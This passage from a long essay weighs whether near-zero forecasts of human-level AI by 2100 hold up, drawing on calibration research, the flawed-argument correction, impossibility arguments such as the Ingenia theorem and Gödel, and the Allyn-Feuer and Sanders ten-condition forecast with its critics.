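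In *On Overconfidence*, published on Slate Star Codex, Alexander argued that someone who is right to give human-level AI a one-in-a-million chance should be able to make a million similar predictions about the next century of technology and get only one wrong. At 25 predictions to a page, a million would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*. He also cited experts who had ruled out technologies shortly before they appeared. The astronomer Joseph de Lalande called hot-air balloons impossible less than a year before the Montgolfier brothers flew one, and in 1901 Wilbur Wright said that people would not fly for fifty years, but he flew two years later. These cases show that experts make such mistakes, but they are little help in estimating how often, because Alexander chose cases where the experts were wrong and did not count the times when people said "never" and were right.

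### What the calibration experiments show

Alexander's stronger evidence came from psychology. A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. In the experiments he cites, people answered factual questions and said how sure they were. Those who were 99 per cent sure were wrong about 20 per cent of the time. Those who gave themselves a one in 100,000 chance of error were wrong 15 per cent of the time. Those who said one in a million were wrong 5 per cent of the time, which is 50,000 times as often as they claimed.

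The best-known work on such extreme confidence is a 1977 series of experiments by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook that describes their work, notes that general-knowledge questions seem to produce unusually high overconfidence, while expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and American weather forecasters show little or none. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that it rains on 70 per cent of the occasions when forecasters give a 70 per cent chance, whereas the experts studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock were often confident and wrong. People are most overconfident about hard questions and can be underconfident about easy ones. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues set out conditions under which overconfidence disappears or reverses.

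The 5 per cent error rate therefore doesn't apply to everyone, and nobody should copy it into a forecast about AI. Still, the exceptions do little to justify certainty about the year 2100. Bridge players, oddsmakers and weather forecasters make the same kind of judgment repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Someone predicting a single event decades away is answering a hard question without that feedback.

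Another of Alexander's examples is closer to the AI debate, because nobody knows the answer yet. In a survey of about 1,400 readers of the forum LessWrong, about 80 were at least 99.9 per cent certain that intelligent aliens exist elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9 per cent certain that they do not. At least 80 of those 250 people, or about one in three, were wrong, though each had put the chance of being wrong at no more than one in a thousand. The AI researchers who were polarised over whether every occupation will be automated by 2100 are in a similar position, and at least one camp will prove to have been badly overconfident.

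### When the argument itself may be wrong

Sceptics who have an argument for their confidence must also allow for the chance that the argument fails. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for this. If X is the event and A means that the argument about it is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The overall probability is an average of the probability the argument implies and the probability one should assign if the argument is flawed, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible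 flaw.

The paper's main example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Only an almost inconceivably reliable argument could justify that number, and scientific arguments are not that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and papers can contain serious mistakes without being retracted. An earlier American collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in a central argument of its safety case, though the estimated risk was still tiny after they repaired it.

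An argument that human-level AI is impossible leaves it no chance unless the argument is flawed, so the forecast depends on how likely a flaw is. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of the argument, and would give human-level AI a 30 per cent chance by 2100 if the argument were flawed, cannot go below 1.5 per cent (5 per cent of 30 per cent). To reach one in a million with the same 30 per cent, they would have to put the chance of a flaw at about one in 300,000.

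A sceptic could instead dispute the 30 per cent and fall back on the base rates if the argument fails. Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability gives about 6 per cent by 2050, and 5 per cent of that is 0.3 per cent, a near-zero forecast. This combination is consistent, but the 6 per cent leaves out everything that AI researchers have achieved since 1956. Using the roughly 40 per cent by 2050 that the LEAP experts' median answers imply would raise the result to 2 per cent.

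Further arguments can lower the forecast if they are independent. Two independent arguments, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, would both be wrong only once in 400 times, and the forecast for human-level AI by 2100 would drop from 1.5 per cent to 0.075 per cent. But if they share a premise about what computers cannot do, a mistake in that premise would undermine both, and the second argument would lower the forecast only a little.

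Ord and colleagues argue that nearly any doubt about an estimate very close to zero raises it, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. The same correction lowers extremely high estimates, such as 99.9 per cent confidence that human-level AI will arrive by 2035. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own reasoning. Even with a 90 per cent chance that this reasoning is wrong, the estimate of one in a billion would rise to about one in ten million.

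Very low forecasts often go wrong because of a possibility the forecaster never considered. Alexander mentions investment bankers whose model gave their strategy one chance in 10¹³⁵ of missing its targets in a given year. The strategy missed them in the financial crisis that began the next year. For AI, he suggests two neglected routes. If there is a 1 per cent chance that people will learn to engineer humans far more intelligent than any so far, and a 1 per cent chance that those humans could then build AI this century, that route alone adds one chance in 10,000. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a rat's brain needs only scaling up to reach human level, and a 10 per cent chance that researchers will match the rat this century, that route adds one chance in 100. Alexander made up these inputs, but anyone who gives AI one chance in a million has to put every such route below one in a million,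 including those they have not thought of.

### Is human-level AI like a lottery ticket?

Tiny probabilities are sometimes correct. Any particular sequence of 220 coin tosses has a probability of about 10^-66, although Alexander wrote in *Stop Adding Zeroes* that "nothing is ever 10^-66". Ord and colleagues accept that lotteries could not operate if nobody could judge probabilities below one in a million. *On Overconfidence*, a Slate Star Codex post, also accepts that such judgments are possible. A person can safely say that a given ticket will lose, and could fill all 27 volumes with the names of losing ticket holders. A lottery has millions of possible outcomes, rather than the two possible answers offered in the trivia experiments.

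The best defence of a near-zero forecast is that human-level AI is a very specific outcome among a vast number of possibilities. Alexander compares this to throwing a dart at a board that is almost entirely red. Someone can be extremely confident in predicting red without good aim or special knowledge. Dividing the future into "human-level AI" and "no human-level AI" does not make the two equally likely.

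The probability of winning a lottery can be calculated from the number of tickets and the method of drawing, which are both known. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Counting the possible computer programs would not help, because although almost none of them are intelligent, researchers do not choose programs at random. They keep what works and try to improve it. Almost no arrangement of aluminium and wire is an airliner either, and that fact would have been a terrible guide to whether engineers would build one. Alexander makes a similar point about politics. About 150 million Americans were eligible to be president, but Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 election was not one in 150 million.

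A forecast of human-level AI by 2100 is also much broader than a bet on one lottery ticket. It doesn't specify who builds the system, how it works or in which of the next 74 years it appears. A claim as specific as "A company in Oslo will build human-level AI in March 2043 without using neural networks" deserves a tiny probability. The broader forecast covers an immense number of such outcomes, and nobody knows their combined probability.

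A strict definition of human-level AI is less likely to be met, and a sceptic can fairly insist on one that includes physical work, low cost and learning from few examples. But the sceptic also has to justify how much less likely it is. Someone who gives a purely cognitive version a 20 per cent chance by 2050, and the strict version 0.1 per cent, is saying that even if the cognitive version arrives by then, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that the other requirements will still be unmet.

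## Arguments that human-level AI is impossible or out of reach

A proof that nobody can build human-level AI would be the most direct argument for a near-zero forecast, because it would make base rates irrelevant. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer something close to such a proof. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation and that a program could in principle do what a mind does. But they argue that finding such a program is so hard that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind". They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who tries to build human-level AI under ideal conditions.

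An argument that human-level AI is impossible or out of reach is mistaken if its reasoning would also rule out human brains, since those exist. Most forecasters also define human-level AI by what it can do, so a proof that machines cannot copy people would not show that they cannot do the same work in another way.

### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than n raised to a fixed power. For an input of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

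The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A giant sudoku, for example, is easy to check but may be very hard to fill in. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. The Ingenia theorem depends on a slightly stronger version of this belief, which also rules out methods that use random choices.

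### The Ingenia theorem

Dr. Ingenia can draw as many error-free examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. From these she must find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves roughly as people do. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

To make it precise, they write each situation s as a string of n zeros and ones. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. A program A is good enough if:

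Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program chooses a human-like behaviour in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by blind guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. The margin can shrink as situations become longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia's probability of finding a good enough program can also be small, within the same limit.

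This is a very low bar. If a situation allows ten behaviours and two are human-like, the program has to choose a human-like one only slightly more than 20 per cent of the time.

The proof works by reduction, showing that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. Perfect-vs-Chance starts with a supply of data pairs, each made up of a string of n bits and a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts the label perfectly, or no short program, however slow, beats a coin toss by more than a negligible amount. The task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable, even though the two cases look easy to tell apart.

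Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone trying to solve Perfect-vs-Chance could give it the paired data, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. The method would return a program, which they could test on fresh data. They could repeat this many times and keep the best-scoring program.

If a perfect program exists, the method must at least sometimes find a program that beats a coin toss, and repeating the method enough times makes this almost certain. If no short program can beat a coin toss, none of the programs it finds will, apart from small flukes that more testing would expose. The best score shows which case holds. The procedure takes only polynomial time, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast learning method can't exist.

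Real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia, so van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be at least as hard as hers. They conclude that existing AI systems fail to approximate human behaviour even by the theorem's low standard, and that the impressive ones are "decoys" that rigorous tests will expose. They also argue that building language, reasoning and perception separately would not help, since a fast way to build the parts and join them would be a fast way to build the whole.

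Part of their argument is aimed at companies that call AGI inevitable, but a forecaster can reject that claim and still give AGI a 60 per cent chance by 2100. Only their stronger claim, that success within decades is astronomically unlikely, leads to a near-zero forecast.

### Does the theorem apply to human behaviour?

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that van Rooij and colleagues use the symbol D for two different things. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, meaning how likely each pairing of situation and behaviour is. In their proof, the learning method must work for any D, as long as a fast process could generate the data.

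The reduction needs this change because the data in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour well might learn nothing from those data, and its failure would not show which case held. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern of this kind. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed patterns are too hard to learn, but van Rooij and colleagues needed to show that human behaviour is one of them.

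To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so "classifying ImageNet pictures" can replace "behaving like a human". The proof would then imply that this task is intractable, but neural networks have done it well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which only requires comparing a picture's average brightness with a cut-off.

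The mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is hard. Guerzhoy compares this to SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. SAT is NP-hard, but a fast method exists when each condition involves at most two variables. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, argues more broadly that complexity theory mainly concerns fully general solutions, so it sets no practical limit on what AI or people can do.

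Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only data that a fast process could generate, but Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still allows far too much, including data scrambled by a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains patterns like that.

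A defender could argue that it does, because people can carry out algorithms, including ones whose results are very hard to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms. Their working memory is small, so they write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has an easier task. If the data omit the steps, learning may become impossible for an uninteresting reason. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key that never appears in the data, but that doesn't prevent anyone from building a machine that can reason.

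Repairing the proof would also require a mathematical definition of "human-like". Van Rooij and colleagues describe human-like behaviour as whatever a person might do in a given situation, which is too vague to support a theorem. This description also makes it hard to believe their claim that today's systems fail the theorem's standard. Almost every string of 100 characters is gibberish, so random guessing would practically never produce a reply that a person might write. A chatbot that produced one in a hundred attempts would do far better than chance, and current chatbots succeed much more often than that. The theorem concerns ever longer situations, so success at today's lengths does not refute it, but that success does count against the claim about today's systems.

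The last gap concerns inductive biases, the tendencies that lead every learning method to favour some patterns over others before it is trained on any examples. No method is best for all possible patterns, but a suitable bias can make a particular kind of data much easier to learn. For example, convolutional neural networks detect the same small features across a whole picture, which suits photographs well. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody may ever find suitable biases for human-level AI, but no one has proved that such biases can't be found.

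*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the Ingenia theorem, published Guerzhoy's rebuttal in 2026. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in June 2026 and defends the same position as the theorem, presents the theorem as established without discussing his objection. Neither side has withdrawn its claim, but Guerzhoy's objection is that a specific step is missing, and repeating the theorem does not supply that step.

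### Brains, and machines that are not human-like

Children learn to behave like people from far fewer examples than Dr. Ingenia could draw. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that a child starts with an inherited brain, while the engineer starts with nothing. But that reply would concede that learning human behaviour is feasible with the right starting structure, and they would then have to show that finding this structure is intractable, even though evolution produced it at least once.

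Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if the brain arose through ordinary physical processes, and producing one is intractable assuming that P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP. A simpler response is to doubt that producing a brain is intractable, since the Ingenia theorem does not establish this.

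Even a repaired theorem would cover only machines that behave as people do. A chess program can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose, so it could fail a test of human-likeness because it plays better than people do. A system that learned by trial and error to design bridges or prove theorems would not need to reproduce human behaviour either. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Dr. Ingenia any method, but her goal must be to imitate human behaviour, which most definitions of human-level AI do not require.

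### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Van Rooij and colleagues describe the amount of computation AI-by-Learning requires as astronomical, and *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. NP-hardness does not justify such a prediction, even for the general learning problem. If P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem takes more than polynomial time, but it may still take much less than exponential time. For example, a method that needs 2 to the power of √n steps is not polynomial, but for an input of size 1,000 it takes about 3 billion steps, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer. At size 10,000 it takes about 10³⁰ steps, which is too many to run. Whether the amount of computation is astronomical depends on the exact growth rate and the input size, and the theorem specifies neither.

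Until October 2026, researchers who wanted to claim that a problem needs exponential time could often rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this widely believed conjecture, 3-SAT, the version of SAT with up to three variables in each condition, needs exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in work released on 26 October 2026, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation that month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Here 2^o(n) means that the number of steps grows more slowly than any exponential.

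The Ingenia theorem does not depend on the hypothesis. P versus NP is still open, so one can still assume that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution. The new 3-SAT algorithms beat exponential time without reaching polynomial time, and they do not provide a fast way to learn arbitrary patterns. Results that assumed the hypothesis remain valid as if-then statements, but their assumption is now known to be false. They no longer show that any problem takes exponential time, and the fact that a problem is NP-hard is even less of a reason to expect it. A sceptic who says that building human-level AI would take longer than the sun will last needs a separate argument that the time required grows exponentially.

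### The argument from Gödel's theorem

An older argument starts by denying that thinking is computation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel studied formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems mechanically. He proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He constructed a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved it, it would have proved something false. A sound system therefore cannot prove the statement, so the statement is true.

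In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas applied Gödel's theorem to minds. A computer program that proves theorems is a formal system, so there is a Gödel statement that it can't prove. Lucas argued that a human mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true, so no program can be equivalent to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books from 1989 and 1994, and proposed that the brain uses physical processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. The argument still has supporters. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) cites both men in its case against AGI.

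The argument's main weakness is its claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. The statement is true only if the system is consistent, so the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. This may be possible for a short list of axioms, but a program that matched a human mathematician would be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell just by inspecting it that it never contradicts itself. It might well contradict itself, as mathematicians sometimes do.

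*Paradigms for computation* quotes Penrose as concluding that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound calculation procedure". They could still be using a sound procedure that they cannot know is sound, or one that occasionally makes mistakes, and an AI could use either kind.

People face a similar limit. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. This hardly shows that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

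Penrose exempts brains from his version of the argument by supposing that they use physics nobody has found. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose thinks that human cognition may still be some kind of computation, though not a kind that an ordinary computer can perform. If so, engineers might one day build devices that use the same physics. The argument would then rule out human-level AI only on ordinary computers, which would still be enough for a low forecast over the next few decades.

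Gödel's theorem implies little about how well a program can perform. A program that can't prove its own Gödel statement could still run a company, diagnose patients and find new mathematics. To justify a near-zero forecast with the theorem, one would have to name some work people do that depends on the missing ability.

### The argument from complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible. They claim that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. Such systems, which also include the weather, constantly exchange energy with their surroundings, depend on their own history and can change how they work. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no mathematical model can capture a system like this well enough to reproduce it on a computer. They also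 think that engineers could reach human-level intelligence only by modelling the system that produces it.

They are right that prediction has limits. Nobody can calculate what the weather in Oslo will be on a given day next year, and nobody will ever calculate exactly what a particular person will say in a conversation next spring. But an artificial speaker has to say something sensible of its own, not predict that person's words. A weather simulation can likewise produce realistic storms without predicting the date of any real one.

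The claim that engineers would have to model the brain is weaker still. People can make a system without being able to write equations for it. Farmers bred dogs that herd sheep without a mathematical model of a dog's brain, and evolution produced the human brain without any model. Engineers have also matched many human abilities, from arithmetic to chess, with machines that work quite differently from brains.

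Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a neural network is itself a mathematical model, fitted to a sample of past behaviour, and that it will fail when circumstances change in ways the sample did not cover, as they constantly do in complex systems. This is a serious worry about how well AI copes with unfamiliar situations. But it needs to be tested by experiment, since networks can do well on some examples unlike their training data and badly on others. It also applies to people, who learn from a limited past and often misjudge new circumstances. Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines would never master human conversation in a book that appeared a few months before ChatGPT. Language models have since become fluent without anyone having a mathematical model of the brain.

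### Combining the arguments

The Ingenia theorem assumes that thinking is computation and Penrose's argument denies it, so a sceptic cannot count both as support for the same view of the mind. A sceptic could still use both, one for each possibility. Suppose a sceptic is 90 per cent sure that thinking is computation, accepts that human-level AI is impossible if it is not, and would give human-level AI a 30 per cent chance by 2100 if nothing ruled it out. Before considering the Ingenia theorem, the forecast is 27 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, the sceptic would have to be more than 96 per cent sure both that learning human behaviour is intractable and that learning it is the only way to reach human-level AI.

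## Multiplying many necessary conditions

A forecast can fall below 1 per cent even when every step towards human-level AI looks fairly plausible. If ten independent steps each have a 58 per cent chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 0.4 per cent. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, reached the same figure in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions. Sanders wrote that they nevertheless expected AI to become wildly more powerful over the following decades.

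They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy and took their definition from its rules. They define transformative AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, and do them at roughly human cost or less. A superhuman system that cost more than the workers it replaced would not qualify. Sanders thought AGI that didn't have to meet the cost condition was much more likely by 2043. The paper also gives transformative AGI a 41 per cent chance by 2100, so its near-zero forecast applies only to this demanding definition and a 20-year period.

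### The ten conditions

| Condition, by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier conditions | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
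| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The multiplication follows a standard rule of probability. For three events:

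P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The rule holds whether or not the events are independent, as long as each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier events have happened.

The last five conditions are that disruptions such as war do not delay transformative AGI past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40 per cent, but the chance that war would derail progress at 30 per cent. The chance that all five conditions hold is 38 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for the first five, which therefore account for most of the pessimism.

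The low total comes from several entries together. If running costs were certain to fall far enough, the total would rise only to 2.5 per cent. If the algorithms and fast learning were certain too, it would reach about 10 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that they would struggle to get above 10 per cent. They admitted that this difficulty was partly a result of the method, since multiplying almost any ten probabilities gives a low number. To reach 10 per cent, the ten entries would have to average about 79 per cent.

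### Why the lowest entries are low

The 16 per cent for running costs starts from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. The paper assumes about a million arithmetic operations a second for each synapse, the junction between two neurons. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, which gives 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵, so matching one brain would take 100,000 to a million of them. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, those chips would cost $200,000 to $2 million an hour.

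Chips that were 100 times as cost-effective would lower the price to between $2,000 and $20,000 an hour. To reach $25 an hour, the software would still have to do the brain's work with 80 to 800 times less computation than the paper's estimate for the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought early AGIs might need anything from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ operations a second, and only the lower part of that range is cheap enough.

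Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, found this the least convincing part of the paper. By his reading, its figures implied less than a 15 per cent chance that anyone could match a brain by 2043 with 10¹⁷ operations a second. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, the same figures would make a self-driving car very unlikely to work with 10¹⁶, but he thought the self-driving cars of 2023 ran on about 10¹⁴. Sanders called this an excellent argument and said that perhaps they should revise their view. He added that those cars still coped much worse than people with heavy snow, unmapped routes and crowded car parks, and that these abilities might need far more computation.

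Sanders conceded that the brain estimate might be ten or a hundred times too high, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16 per cent. Even raising that figure to 36 per cent would bring the total to 0.9 per cent if nothing else changed.

The second-lowest entry, 40 per cent for fast learning, concerns calendar time. If researchers invented the algorithms in 2038, the systems would have about five years to learn nearly every job, including some that take people decades to master. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned board games quickly because a computer can simulate the game and calculate who won. Driving is harder to simulate, and mistakes on real roads can do serious harm. Sanders gave the example of a swimming instructor, who can't learn by trial and error on thousands of children. He also doubted that a system could learn to be a chief executive in under two years unless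 it learned much faster than people do.

Christiano replied that developers can run thousands of copies of a system and pool what they learn. He thought that would be enough even if 10,000 copies cut the learning time only tenfold. He also argued that AI systems could learn research work without slow physical practice, and then help automate the physical jobs. Sanders agreed with much of this but expected the real world to limit the speed of learning, no matter how many copies ran.

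The entries for algorithms and robots are higher, at 60 per cent each. Sanders said that 20 years was a short time and that AI researchers had often been overconfident, but he considered higher figures for algorithms completely reasonable. He also observed that many people would gladly operate a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, yet hardly anyone employed them to do so. These operators already have human-level intelligence, so the robot bodies were probably not good enough. Christiano thought that whether a body was good enough depended on the AI, because a more capable system could do more with a worse body.

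### Steps that succeed or fail together

Several critics argued that the paper treated closely related developments as separate obstacles. Better algorithms need less computation, for example, so they reduce both the running cost and the number of chips required. Christiano compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities, each following a bell curve, is above average by requiring every quantity to be above its own average. That gives one chance in 32, but the true chance is one in two, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another. He later withdrew part of this criticism, because the paper's section on running costs allows for software much more efficient than the brain.

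A shared cause can make the joint chance much higher than it looks. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI progress turns out to be fast in general, in which case each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance. Otherwise each has a 48.75 per cent chance. Someone asked about any one step in isolation should answer 58 per cent:

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.4875 = 0.58

Multiplying ten of these answers gives 0.4 per cent. But the chance that all ten steps succeed is:

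0.20 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.80 × 0.4875¹⁰ = 0.12

That is about 28 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the fast-progress case. The forecaster judged each step correctly on its own, but should have multiplied the chances of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Those chances rise because each success makes the fast-progress case more likely. They are 58 per cent for the first step, 64 per cent for the second, 71 per cent for the third and about 95 per cent for the tenth, and the product of all ten is 12 per cent.

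Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem and said they had allowed for it. Their 46 per cent for chips and power assumes that companies build factories and power stations much faster than they did in 2023, and Sanders said the figure would be far lower without that assumption. They also raised their estimates of the risks of war, regulation and engineered pandemics for a world approaching transformative AGI. Critics who say the paper simply multiplies independent probabilities therefore misdescribe it.

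But the forecaster may change the later estimates too little, because it is hard to imagine a world in which several unlikely things have already happened. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found a likely example in the entry for war. Much of the paper's discussion of war is about an invasion of Taiwan, where one company made nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. If chip production had already grown massively, as the fifth condition requires, Taiwan would probably matter much less. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the paper's figure might be too pessimistic.

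The disruption estimates also depend on when AGI would otherwise have arrived. Sanders explained that a war might delay AGI by only a few years, but that could easily push it past 2043 because they expected it near the end of the period, if at all. If AGI were otherwise due in 2033, the same war would probably not matter. A reader who raises the chances of the technical steps should therefore also raise the chances of surviving disruption, because changing only one row of the table will understate the effect.

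The two sides disagreed most about how much AI would speed up its own development. Erich Grunewald, another critic, argued that a world on course for transformative AGI in 2043 would already have very capable systems doing research in 2030 and 2035. These systems would make it easier to design chips and expand factories, and would make severe depressions less likely to stop progress. Sanders expected a smaller effect. He said that automating half of the work at a laboratory with 400 employees would give it the output of 800, but that it would still be held back by the tasks AI did badly and by the shortage of computers for experiments. He added that an AGI could not help build the resources needed to create it, which is true, although its less capable predecessors could help.

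### Other routes to the same result

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked their critics to name any routes they had missed. They had kept the steps general, without assuming any particular algorithm, to avoid ruling routes out. Their one firm technical assumption was that the system would almost certainly run on ordinary semiconductor chips from expensive factories.

Ngo replied that the paper includes five kinds of event that could delay progress but none that could accelerate it. He proposed three: an international race like the one to the moon, an economic boom that greatly increases investment in AI, and an AGI that is too expensive for ordinary work but good enough at science to make the missing breakthroughs. If each has a 5 per cent chance of putting the world back on course, the chance that at least one does so is about 14 per cent. He calculated that this would raise the paper's overall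 probability to about 14 per cent, with its other figures unchanged. If each event has a 1 per cent chance, the overall probability is about 3 per cent.

Ngo admitted that catching up might be harder than falling behind. By the paper's figures, a world on course only just reaches the target, while one not on course often misses it by decades. Sanders nevertheless said that including such events was very reasonable and gave much higher numbers.

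Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the general mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many stages, overlooks the alternatives to each, and gets a tiny probability. A well-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 article on Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first stages is probably more popular than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the later stages should be better than even.

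One commenter thought it premature to call this a fallacy based on two examples. Businesses use the same method to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, and it works fairly well. Unlike AGI forecasters, however, businesses can measure what share of the people who reach each stage go on to the next, and those shares are already conditional probabilities.

Breaking a forecast into steps also corrects people's tendency to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. In experiments published in 1973, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose which of two events to bet on. Most preferred drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, which has a 48 per cent chance, to a single draw with a 50 per cent chance. People who picture AGI as one invention may similarly forget that somebody must also make it cheap, build the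 robots and supply the electricity. But Bar-Hillel also found that people preferred the single draw to getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 per cent red, which has a 52 per cent chance. They underestimated an outcome that could happen in several ways, and people who forecast from a list of necessary conditions tend to do the same.

### The inputs in 2026

Chip production is the easiest of the paper's inputs to check. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate it would grow nearly 100-fold in five years. This favours a probability above the paper's 46 per cent, although part of the growth comes from better chips, which do not require more factories. Growth has also slowed from about sixfold in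 2023, and shortages of power or factories could slow it further over the remaining 17 years.

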